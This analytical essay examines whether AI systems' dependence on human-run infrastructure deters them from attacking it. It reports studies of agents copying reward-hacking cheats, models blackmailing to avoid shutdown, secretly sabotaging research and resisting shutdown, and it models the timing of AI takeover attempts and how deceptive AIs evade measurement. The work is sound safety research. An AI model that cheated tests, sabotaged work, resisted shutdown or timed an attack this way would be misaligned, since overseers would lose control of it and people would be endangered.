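Suppose the guesses of any two AIs have a correlation of 0.8, while each guess still has a standard deviation of 2 years. Then 80% of the variance comes from an error that all the AIs share, and only 20% from errors of their own. The standard deviation of each AI's own error is 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 years, and only this error separates the first attacker from the rest. The average date of the first attack becomes

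10 − 3.24 × 0.89 ≈ 7.1 years,

which is about what eight or nine independent AIs would produce.

The shared error has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.8 ≈ 1.8 years, and it moves every guess at once. About one time in 44, it shortens all of them by at least 3.6 years. If it shortens them by 3.6 years, about 740 of the 1,000 AIs would plan to attack before year 7. With independent errors, about 67 would, which is also the average over all possible shared errors. Correlation therefore makes early attacks rarer without reducing the average number of AIs that would attack too soon, because when early attacks do happen, many AIs attack at about the same time.

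The simpler formula changes in the same way. If 1,000 AIs always made the same decision, the chance of an attack would drop from 63% to 0.1%, but any attack would involve all 1,000.

A correlation near 0.8 is plausible even for different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions about past events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. These models are old, and 0.77 probably overstates how alike they are, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they work independently.

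Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models in a way that mostly avoids this problem. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, AI systems' errors will become less independent as the systems improve. Neither study measured how AIs judge their own readiness to attack or survive. Copies of one model doing different jobs would also see different information, which could lead them to different judgments.

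If the AIs are alike enough, perhaps none of them would attack early. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion under his forum post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that deceptive AIs with the same aims could coordinate and wait for the best moment, so they would turn on people all at once or not at all. Such an AI would not need to hurry for fear of being replaced, because its replacement would probably have the same aims. Another participant replied that humans are also very similar and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems could come into conflict if each had goals about what happened to itself.

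A later commenter in the same discussion defended Hubinger on different grounds, suggesting that AIs might become good at deceiving people, and at knowing whether they could take over, before they were able to do so. In that case no AI would try until it was likely to succeed. This is probably the best answer to titotal, but it requires AIs to learn to judge their own strength early, and current systems have been measured to be overconfident, which is some reason to doubt that. Coordination would not help if all the copies shared the same mistake, because they would agree to act at the wrong time.

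AIs could also fail together without a common plan. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a chain reaction that starts with a local shock, such as a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few automated systems malfunction in response, which makes the disturbance worse. More systems then face conditions unlike those they learned to handle, and they start failing too.

### Whether bad conduct spreads between AIs

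AIs can also copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and correct code would fail it. They had instructions not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent that rigged its code to pass the faulty test was cheating.

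Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the record that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected nearly every cheat. With this reviewer, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

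In another experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbors but not whether that code had passed. One agent in each network cheated in every round by design. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

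The formula treats *e* as fixed, but if misconduct spreads, researchers who test AIs one at a time may measure a very low *e* that becomes much higher once another AI has acted.

However, the experiments are not evidence that attacks would spread. A teammate's cheat gave the agents a working method for passing a test that honest code could not pass, whereas a failed attack would show other AIs a method that does not work. The agents often said they cheated because an earlier cheat had been accepted, but no automatic check would accept an attack. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, with little at stake. In the networks, the cheating also stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat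 that the check had accepted.

titotal has a different reason to expect that one attack would set off others. Hostile AIs that saw a security crackdown coming might decide to attack at once because they expected people to find them anyway. An AI could reason this way without any tendency to imitate, so the result for Claude Opus 5.5 is not much reassurance on this point.

### What could prevent an early attack

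The table above suggests that an early attack is much less likely if only two or three AIs could launch one. titotal doubts that there will be so few, especially if each version of a model counts separately. But *N* in the formula includes only the AIs that could do serious damage, so people can lower it by giving fewer systems access to critical equipment.

AIs might also be extremely averse to risk. An AI that waited until it was 99.999% sure of victory might still win even if it attacked too early. titotal accepts that some AIs might be this cautious but sees no reason to expect that all would be. An AI that valued victory highly enough would attack even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. titotal thinks such fanatical AIs are unlikely, but expects a weaker version of this problem, because less capable AIs may be more desperate if they know that better ones will soon replace them.

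A high threshold also helps only if the AI's confidence matches its actual chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro rated its success as almost certain before it began the software tasks set by Kaddour and colleagues, then failed most of them, so requiring near-certainty would hardly have held it back.

Other AIs might stop the reckless one. titotal thinks a cartel of hostile AIs that polices its members would be hard to hold together, because AIs trained in very different conditions could not be sure the others were rational, each could gain a great deal by betraying the group, and people might discover the plot. But AIs that depend on people have a stronger reason to restrain one another than the members of such a cartel do, since a collapse would destroy them all. Well-behaved AIs could also help, and they could work with people openly.

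Vaid's results give this idea some support. In one experiment, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, only 12 did. After two warnings only 2 did, though even 2 in 80 would be too many if each could take down a power grid. Warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

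The simulation results also depend on how fast AI improves and how hard an attack is. In one version, titotal had developers release AIs over 50 years. During that time, the preparation an AI needs falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation of its guess at that requirement falls from 10 years to 0.1. An early AI that guesses three standard deviations too low plans to attack in year 70. The last AIs, which guess much more accurately, are ready in about year 51, so the first attack comes from an AI that has prepared for long enough. When titotal cut the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the early AI planned to attack in about year 40, and the first attack was premature again.

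A much faster rise in capability could have a similar effect. titotal concedes that the argument fails if an AI can go from harmless to world-destroying almost at once, because no weaker AI would have time to attack first. But titotal considers such a fast rise very unlikely, and adds that AIs too weak to set it off might still attack before it began.

A sudden rise in intelligence could weaken the dependence argument, though, by making miscalculation more dangerous. An AI that became brilliant within a month would still run on power stations that people operate, because robots and factories take longer to build. It might be able to destroy civilization years before it could survive on its own. If many copies were running, people would be relying on every copy to recognize that it could not yet survive without them.

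## Short horizons and indifference to survival

An AI might correctly judge that it could not survive without people and still attack, because it cares little about surviving. The dependence argument assumes that the AI cares enough about keeping its power supply to give up something it wants now.

This assumption fails in three cases. The AI may care about the future but discount it steeply. Its aim may end with its current task. Or it may place no value on continuing to exist, or accept its own destruction to get something it wants more. The first two cases make a system *myopic*, meaning that it gives little or no weight to what happens after its current task or a short period. An AI with no interest in its own survival, however, could still have plans that stretch over centuries.

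By its own standards, such an AI may not be miscalculating at all, since it gets what it values.

### Steep discounting

An AI that discounts the future multiplies the value of an outcome by some number *g*, between 0 and 1, for every hour it has to wait. An outcome *T* hours away then counts for *g*^*T* of its full value. If an act brings an immediate gain *G* and a loss *D* after *T* hours, the AI acts when

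*G* > *g*^*T* × *D*.

Suppose *g* is 0.99, so that an outcome loses 1% of its weight with each hour of delay. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, its weight falls to 0.99^720, or about 0.0007. A loss 1,000 times as large as the gain would then count for about 0.7 times the gain, so the AI would act. The loss would have to be nearly 1,400 times the gain to deter it.

The same AI would still care about a power cut two days away, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, an outcome 48 hours away keeps about 62% of its weight. Steep discounting therefore first removes the AI's reason to protect infrastructure whose loss would take a long time to affect it. It might refuse to black out its own data center this week but see almost no reason not to wreck the factories that make its replacement chips.

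### Aims that end with the task

Some AIs might care about nothing after a certain point. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers AIs whose only aim is to score well in training. One version cares about its reward in the current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward with its current one. It gives full weight to everything until the episode ends and none to what happens afterwards. It would therefore damage infrastructure it depends on for any gain within the episode, however small, if the resulting loss came after the episode ended.

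An episode might be a single answer or months of work. If the AI gets its reward after building one training exercise, it probably won't have time to overpower humanity first. Takeover becomes a much more plausible way to score well if the AI regards its whole deployment as one episode. Some AIs might care only about the reward that follows from a single action. Redwood Research thinks such an AI would find takeover nearly impossible. It notes that developers could try to create one deliberately by having an overseer approve each step based on its long-term merits, so that the AI doesn't need to look ahead.

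The dependence argument is weakest when episodes are of intermediate length, long enough for the AI to benefit from an attack but too short for it to suffer from the damage. In a month, an AI might have time to benefit from sabotaging a rival's chip factory, but the resulting chip shortage would come years too late to matter to it. Such an AI also has no reason to delay an attack until it can manage alone, because it cares about nothing after the current episode.

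An AI that cares only about the present might still be more careful about later damage if it isn't sure when it is running. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, imagines a button that takes 10 points of reward from every agent running after a certain time. If pressing the button earned the AI 1 point, a 10% chance that it was running after that time would cancel the gain, because 0.1 × 10 = 1. The post treats this effect as a problem, because it means that limiting an AI's horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

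### No stake in survival

An AI might have a goal that it can achieve without surviving, such as making sure that nobody ever builds a certain rival system. Suppose it values cooperation at 0.6 and failure at 0, as before, but values bringing down civilization at 0.8 even if it dies too. If it is 90% sure that it can do this, the attack is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to it. That is more than the 0.6 it gets from cooperation, so it would attack even if it thought it had no chance of surviving.

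The usual reason to expect AIs to value survival is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) replies that an AI may have many goals, some of which could conflict with survival, so nobody can conclude that it will protect itself without knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

Thorstad suggests that AIs may accept their own end, and offers this as a reason to doubt that they will resist being shut down. If he is right, a misaligned AI would be easier to stop but also harder to deter, because the dependence argument works only if the AI minds being switched off. He adds that a catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals, including any concern for human welfare. An AI indifferent to its own survival might therefore still hold back from causing one.

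### Heninger's reply

In his essay for AI Impacts, Heninger asks why an AI would care if it doomed itself. The scenario he criticizes assumes an AI with long-term goals, which must survive to ensure those goals continue to be met. He doesn't think it's obvious that a transformative AI would have such goals, and his argument no longer applies if it has none.

But he points out that a short horizon would also remove much of the reason to expect an attack. People fear that an AI will try to control as many resources as possible because resources help with nearly any long-term goal. An AI whose goals extend only to this evening has far less use for them.

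Heninger compares the remaining risk to murder-suicide. Some people choose to destroy others and themselves, so he thinks the possibility deserves attention, even if it feels like less of a problem than intelligent beings that kill to gain power.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* partly agrees, describing AIs that aim to score well as notably safer, in many ways, than "classic schemers", which hide long-term aims until they can act on them. Score-seeking AIs should also be easier to catch. In the earlier essay, Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training inside a sealed environment. An AI with long-term aims would behave well so that developers would deploy it. An AI that cares only about the current episode would have no reason to hold back and should give itself the highest reward, provided it believed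 the offer.

### Where the reply falls short

Heninger's reply explains why a short-sighted AI would have little reason to kill everyone. It doesn't cover an AI that damages something vital for a much smaller reason.

Suppose an AI's reward depends on finishing a calculation by midnight, and it can override the limit on how much electricity its data center draws. Overriding the limit may ruin a transformer that takes a year to replace. The AI gains very little by doing this and has no interest in power over anyone, but if the transformer fails after midnight, the failure doesn't reduce its reward. It is less clear whether such a system could do damage on a much larger scale, since large attacks usually take planning.

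Many short-sighted systems could also wear down something they all need without any of them attacking it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested this in a simulation where four copies of one model shared an energy reserve. Each copy had spare electricity by day and too little at night. The researchers told each copy to maintain its own supply throughout the run, and warned that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone.

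Over 24 rounds, the reserve refilled itself, fastest when it was half full. The four copies together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it per round. When it could replace that much or more, all three models tested kept it healthy. In the scarcest condition it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round, so the copies had to give up some of their electricity to preserve it. They mostly failed to, and the reserve ran almost completely dry in 29 of 30 runs. More than 90% of the resulting shortfall came in the second half of the run.

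Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what perfectly selfish agents would do in the same position. Agents that multiplied the value of future electricity by a factor *g* of 0.95 for each round of delay preserved the reserve, while agents with a *g* of 0.90 drained it. The models' results in the scarce conditions resembled those of selfish agents with a *g* of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Selfishness alone does not explain the outcome, because more patient selfish agents would have done better.

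The researchers don't conclude that the models discount the future at this rate. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could also have had the same effect. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in an earlier set of shared-resource simulations to an inability to reason about long-term consequences. Such an inability would be easier to fix than indifference, because better reasoning should help. With more reasoning, Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did not improve.

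When the reserve ran out, the copies could still buy electricity from the grid. Real AI systems that wore down the grid would have no such backup. Researchers have proposed making AI safer by giving it a short horizon, so that it has no use for long schemes. The simulation suggests that this protection may not extend to a population of such systems.

### How current models weigh delay

Tests with money suggest that leading models are fairly patient by default. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. The models' choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models tended to choose more consistently.

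If an AI applied those rates to its own future, losing all its chips in six years would still matter about 50% to 80% as much as losing them now, so this discounting would hardly weaken the dependence argument. But the models were handling someone else's money and may have been repeating sensible financial advice.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) also found that models discount the future less steeply than people do, by a factor of three to eight. But this preference was unstable. Asking the models to reason step by step made one small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

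The researchers also gave models a deadline of one to five years and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Among 29 other models, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple rule that failed over longer periods.

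*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices between sooner and later rewards didn't follow any normal pattern of discounting. The models tested included small ones such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, so this finding doesn't contradict the steadier results for leading models.

Even in capable models, patience may depend on the instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's preference by altering its internal activity, which at the best setting multiplied the odds of it favoring the long-term answer by about 3.4. If time horizons are this easy to change, a model that looks patient in a questionnaire may be much less patient when its instructions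 stress a deadline.

### Whether models value their own continuation

The evidence that AI systems want to survive is mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that in their tests a year earlier, models from across the industry would blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behavior in its own models.

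Their new examples mostly involve other motives. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project and objected to an experiment that it thought would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. An AI that acts on an objection like this is protecting something other than itself, so the prospect of its own shutdown might not deter it. However, the researchers were searching for failures, and in 12 of the runs Gemini mentioned that the situation might be a test.

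A model that resists shutdown may be trying to finish its task rather than to survive. Thorstad reviews a study in which models working through math problems learned that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. Some got around the shutdown and kept working. But they had been instructed to complete the problems, and when researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly says that when a small model chooses to continue rather than stop in a simpler test, the choice does not show that it has a motive to survive.

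AI agents favored themselves in a simulated fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a lake, and each needed seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. In the harshest version, the lake eventually supplied only 28 of the 35 units they needed. The agents could propose and vote on laws, including laws that removed one of them. In seven of the eight models tested, agents were less likely to support their own proposal if it turned out to remove them instead of another agent. For Qwen 3.5 122B, support fell from 85% to 3%.

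The agents wanted to stay in the game, but this didn't help them do so. They voted down most removals, and only one of 40 groups reached the end without an agent starving. Their preference also varied with the instructions. When Rehm kept the proposed law the same and changed one sentence of the prompt, the share of agents voting for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%. Appeals to a duty to the community made agents much more willing to accept their own removal, but had less effect on their willingness to remove others.

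Training can also strengthen a model's preference to keep running. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on sample answers that argued against a shutdown. The effect carried over to new situations most strongly when the answers gave the model's first-person reasons for continuing. Whether a future AI prefers to avoid losing its power supply may therefore depend a good deal on choices its developers make for other reasons.

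### What training on short tasks teaches

Training can make a model short-sighted even when it scores well. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, a task in which an agent must give up some reward now to learn which option is best. The models did well, even in runs six times longer than those they had trained on. But they had become greedy, tending to choose whatever already looked good instead of exploring other options. The paper attributes this to training data with few examples of useful exploration.

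*Reward hacking* is a more familiar result of training on scored tasks. A model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn the reward without doing what its developers intended, as when a coding model rigs the tests of its own program. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to do this. As training continued, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so. However, it scored 0% on the paper's main test for broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, is more pessimistic and describes recent evidence that reward hacking generalizes widely.

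Reward hacking shows that a model will sacrifice its developers' aims for a score, but it reveals little about how far ahead the model plans. The model might be repeating a trick that worked in training or seeking the reward for the current episode. It might also have long-term aims and cheat because a low score would lead training to change them. Redwood Research judges that the misalignment in current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles an aim to do well in training and tests.

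None of these experiments compared models trained on short tasks with otherwise similar models trained on long ones, so they don't show whether training on longer tasks lengthens a model's horizon. If it does, the effect on safety would be mixed. An AI that had learned to care about the outcome of a month-long project would have a reason to keep the power on for that month, but it could also benefit from attacks that took up to a month to produce results.

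Developers may also lengthen an AI's horizon by accident. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep training away visible reward-seeking, they may be left with AIs that want above all to remain in use and will give up immediate reward to do so. Such an AI would have a strong reason to protect the grid for as long as it depended on people to keep it running. It would also be more patient than the systems it replaced and harder to detect.

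## Erratic failures that serve no goal

An AI that values its survival, knows that it depends on people and judges its chances well might still damage the power grid, because its actions don't reliably follow from its aims. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of AI systems' error is erratic in this way. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

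The dependence argument doesn't cover such an accident, because it assumes that the AI compares *p*, its estimated chance of prevailing and surviving, with its action threshold and holds back when *p* is lower. Suppose an AI puts *p* at 0.09, has a threshold of 0.6, and once in every 10,000 decisions does something unrelated to its aims. Making it more dependent on people might lower *p* to 0.01, and treating it better might raise the threshold to 0.9, but neither would change how often it does these unrelated things.

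### The hot-mess hypothesis

The idea began with the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who noticed that stories about a misaligned AI taking over the world usually assume that a very intelligent AI will also pursue its goal very consistently. He wrote that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they often undermine themselves. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

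He tested it with a small survey of scientists. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by how well each entity's behavior fitted a single consistent set of goals. None of them knew his hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organizations and among machine-learning models, those ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as less coherent.

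This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. Only 14 people took part, all with similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. People may also mistake a clever animal's behavior for disorder when they can't see its purpose.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and *variance* is the part that comes from the attempts differing among themselves:

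error = bias² + variance.

*Incoherence* is then the share of the error that is random:

incoherence = variance / error.

A value of 0 means the system makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose two AI systems each attempt 100 tasks, many times over. System A always fails the same 10 tasks and always completes the other 90. System B has a 10% chance of failing any task. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. If a system fails a task with probability *f*, its bias² on that task is *f*² and its variance is *f*(1 − *f*), which add up to *f*. Over the 100 tasks this gives:

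| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 10 × 1² = 10 | 100 × 0.1² = 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Total error | 10 | 10 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

Both systems fail 10% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. But an operator could learn to keep System A away from the ten tasks it fails, while no list of tasks to avoid would help with System B.

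Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

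They also built an artificial test in which the right goal was known exactly. They trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Then they let each model run on its own for 2,048 steps and measured where it ended up.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error was random. This held across all the tasks and leading models they measured. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between the two options on almost every attempt. It is hard to apply the dependence argument to a system that gives such inconsistent answers about being switched off.

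Models also reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent. Telling models to reason longer, however, improved their accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced their incoherence.

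Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. In the artificial test, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

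The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is random, averaging 32 answers would cut the random share of the remaining error to about 3%. This doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, such as shutting down a power station, because the AI can't repeat them and average the results.

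Later studies confirm that agents still vary between attempts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. The effect of reasoning on this variation is less clear. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading passages to questions from a graduate economics exam. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while models that reasoned varied their answers more, but both effects were small.

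Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked models each question 20 times and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong attempts often all gave the same answer, and this clustering was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

The results conflict partly because the two teams counted different answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 11 times out of 20 and the right answer the other 9 times, Shen and Yao's measure leaves out the right answers and treats the errors as completely consistent. The pass/fail calculation above gives an *f* of 0.55 and an incoherence of 0.45. Shen and Yao also looked only at questions the model usually gets wrong, where consistent mistakes are most likely. Still, their results weaken the case that AI systems in general become more erratic as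 they improve.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that the paper's technical measure of incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. (The research came from a fellowship program run by Anthropic, an AI company.) In the post's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of almost exactly 1, but this doesn't show that the model is unable to pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

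One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The author also listed two kinds of coherence the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt fit together.

Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologized for parts of the blog post, which he said the team had put together hastily. He thinks the model in the example would be much safer than one with consistent errors. Its misbehavior would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time, unless developers had trained it toward a harmful goal.

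That defense is weaker for behavior within a single attempt. Suppose an AI works for a power company in 100 week-long runs and spends the whole of one run on organized sabotage. Its failure rate is 1%, so the pass/fail calculation gives an incoherence of 0.99. The calculation always gives 1 − *f* for a single task with failure rate *f*, so any rare failure looks almost entirely random, whatever caused it.

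A commenter on the post doubted that such a week would happen, because an AI that picked its goals at random would probably pick a different one the next day and achieve very little. This seems right for a system that keeps losing track of what it was doing, but an agent that writes its plan down could stick to a bad goal for as long as it kept reading its notes.

Another criticism in the post was that the paper leaves out AIs that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That would be true of its behavior as a whole, but during testing such an AI would behave well on purpose, so researchers would see only its accidental slips and measure high incoherence. Low measured bias is therefore poor evidence that a system has no hidden plan.

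The post also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. But those two are the opinion survey and the artificial test with very small models. The third, which uses real language models, gave mixed results, so the post seems to be right that the paper offers little support for a general trend.

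### Length, difficulty and different kinds of failure

The post accepted that incoherence rises with task length, but another critic questioned what this shows. Long reasoning can probably make more of the possible answers look plausible than short reasoning can. If so, the longer half of the attempts would vary more because of the questions, and the comparison would reveal nothing about the models.

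When the researchers told models to reason longer, incoherence mostly fell. This was the paper's closest test of whether length causes incoherence, so unusually long reasoning is probably a sign that a model is struggling rather than a cause of its incoherence. Operators could still use it as a warning, for example by pausing an agent before it touches important equipment if it has taken far more steps than usual.

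Everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, so some readers thought the result was trivial, but more mistakes don't automatically mean a larger random share. If System B's chance of failing each task rose from 10% to 60%, its variance would rise from 9 to 24 and its bias² from 1 to 36. Its incoherence would therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.4, even though its results would vary more.

A third critic argued that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of a warning it read early in a long task, never look for the information that would have revealed the danger, or take everything into account and still choose badly. To distinguish these causes, the critic proposed repeating the warning just before the decision. An agent that then behaved well had lost track of the warning, while one that behaved well only after a prompt to gather more information had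 failed to look.

The critic expected lost information to explain most of the incoherence in long tasks, but reported no tests of this. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead divides the causes into chance events while the agent works, unclear instructions, and changes in the agent's strategy between attempts.

Losing track of earlier information is particularly relevant to the dependence argument. An AI might read at the start of a month-long job that a certain substation powers its data center, then three weeks later schedule that substation for shutdown, even though it could have explained why this was a bad idea if asked. A reminder at the right moment would be an easy fix, but someone would have to know when to give it.

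### What randomness does to an attack

An erratic AI can't be relied on to refrain from an attack, but it would also struggle to complete a long one. Suppose it has a 95% chance of staying on track at each step of a plan, and a single lapse makes the plan fail. It would complete a 10-step plan about 60% of the time and a 100-step plan about 0.6% of the time. These figures are probably too low, because real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

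This protection shrinks as AI systems improve. With a 99.9% chance of staying on track at each step, the AI would complete the 100-step plan about 90% of the time. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the leading AI companies are working hard to reduce their systems' total error but make no real effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. Fewer errors per step make a long attack easier, even if all the remaining errors are random. The share of error that Hägele and colleagues measured therefore doesn't show how long a plan a system could carry out.

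Sohl-Dickstein had already allowed for something similar in 2023. He suggested treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.3, effectiveness rises from 8 to 30. The agent would be less coherent than before but more dangerous.

Randomness also makes it unlikely that many copies will fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of disconnecting a piece of grid equipment for no reason. On average, one copy does this each day. If the copies err independently, the chance that ten or more do it on the same day is about one in nine million. Copies that shared a mistake would fail less often but all at once, as with early attacks.

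Incoherence mainly makes a long, coordinated takeover less likely, and self-interest is also most likely to deter that kind of attack. Neither gives much protection against a single destructive command, which takes no planning and might serve no purpose.

### Small shares of large numbers

Random errors can be numerous even when incoherence is low. Suppose AI systems take 10 billion actions a day and get one in a million wrong. If 5% of those errors are random, the systems would make about 500 random errors a day. Most would probably be harmless, but how many do harm depends on what the systems control.

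Other industries limit the absolute number of failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An hour of flight is very different from an action by an AI, but at one catastrophe per billion actions, the AI systems in this example would cause ten a day. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

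Tests on the scale of the hot-mess experiments would mostly miss failures this rare. If a model does something disastrous once in 1,000 attempts at a task, 30 attempts would miss it 97% of the time, and researchers would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An act that happens once in a billion decisions could easily appear for the first time after developers had put the system in charge of something important. Sohl-Dickstein finds it reassuring that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, and so less likely to surprise people, but this applies mainly to common errors.

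### Erratic and consistently mistaken systems

An erratic system is easy to confuse with one that consistently pursues a self-defeating plan, because either can cut off its own power. Suppose one AI knows that it needs a certain substation and normally protects it, but once in many thousands of decisions disconnects it for no reason. Another AI wrongly believes that its data center has months of backup power, so it disconnects the same substation whenever doing so helps with another aim.

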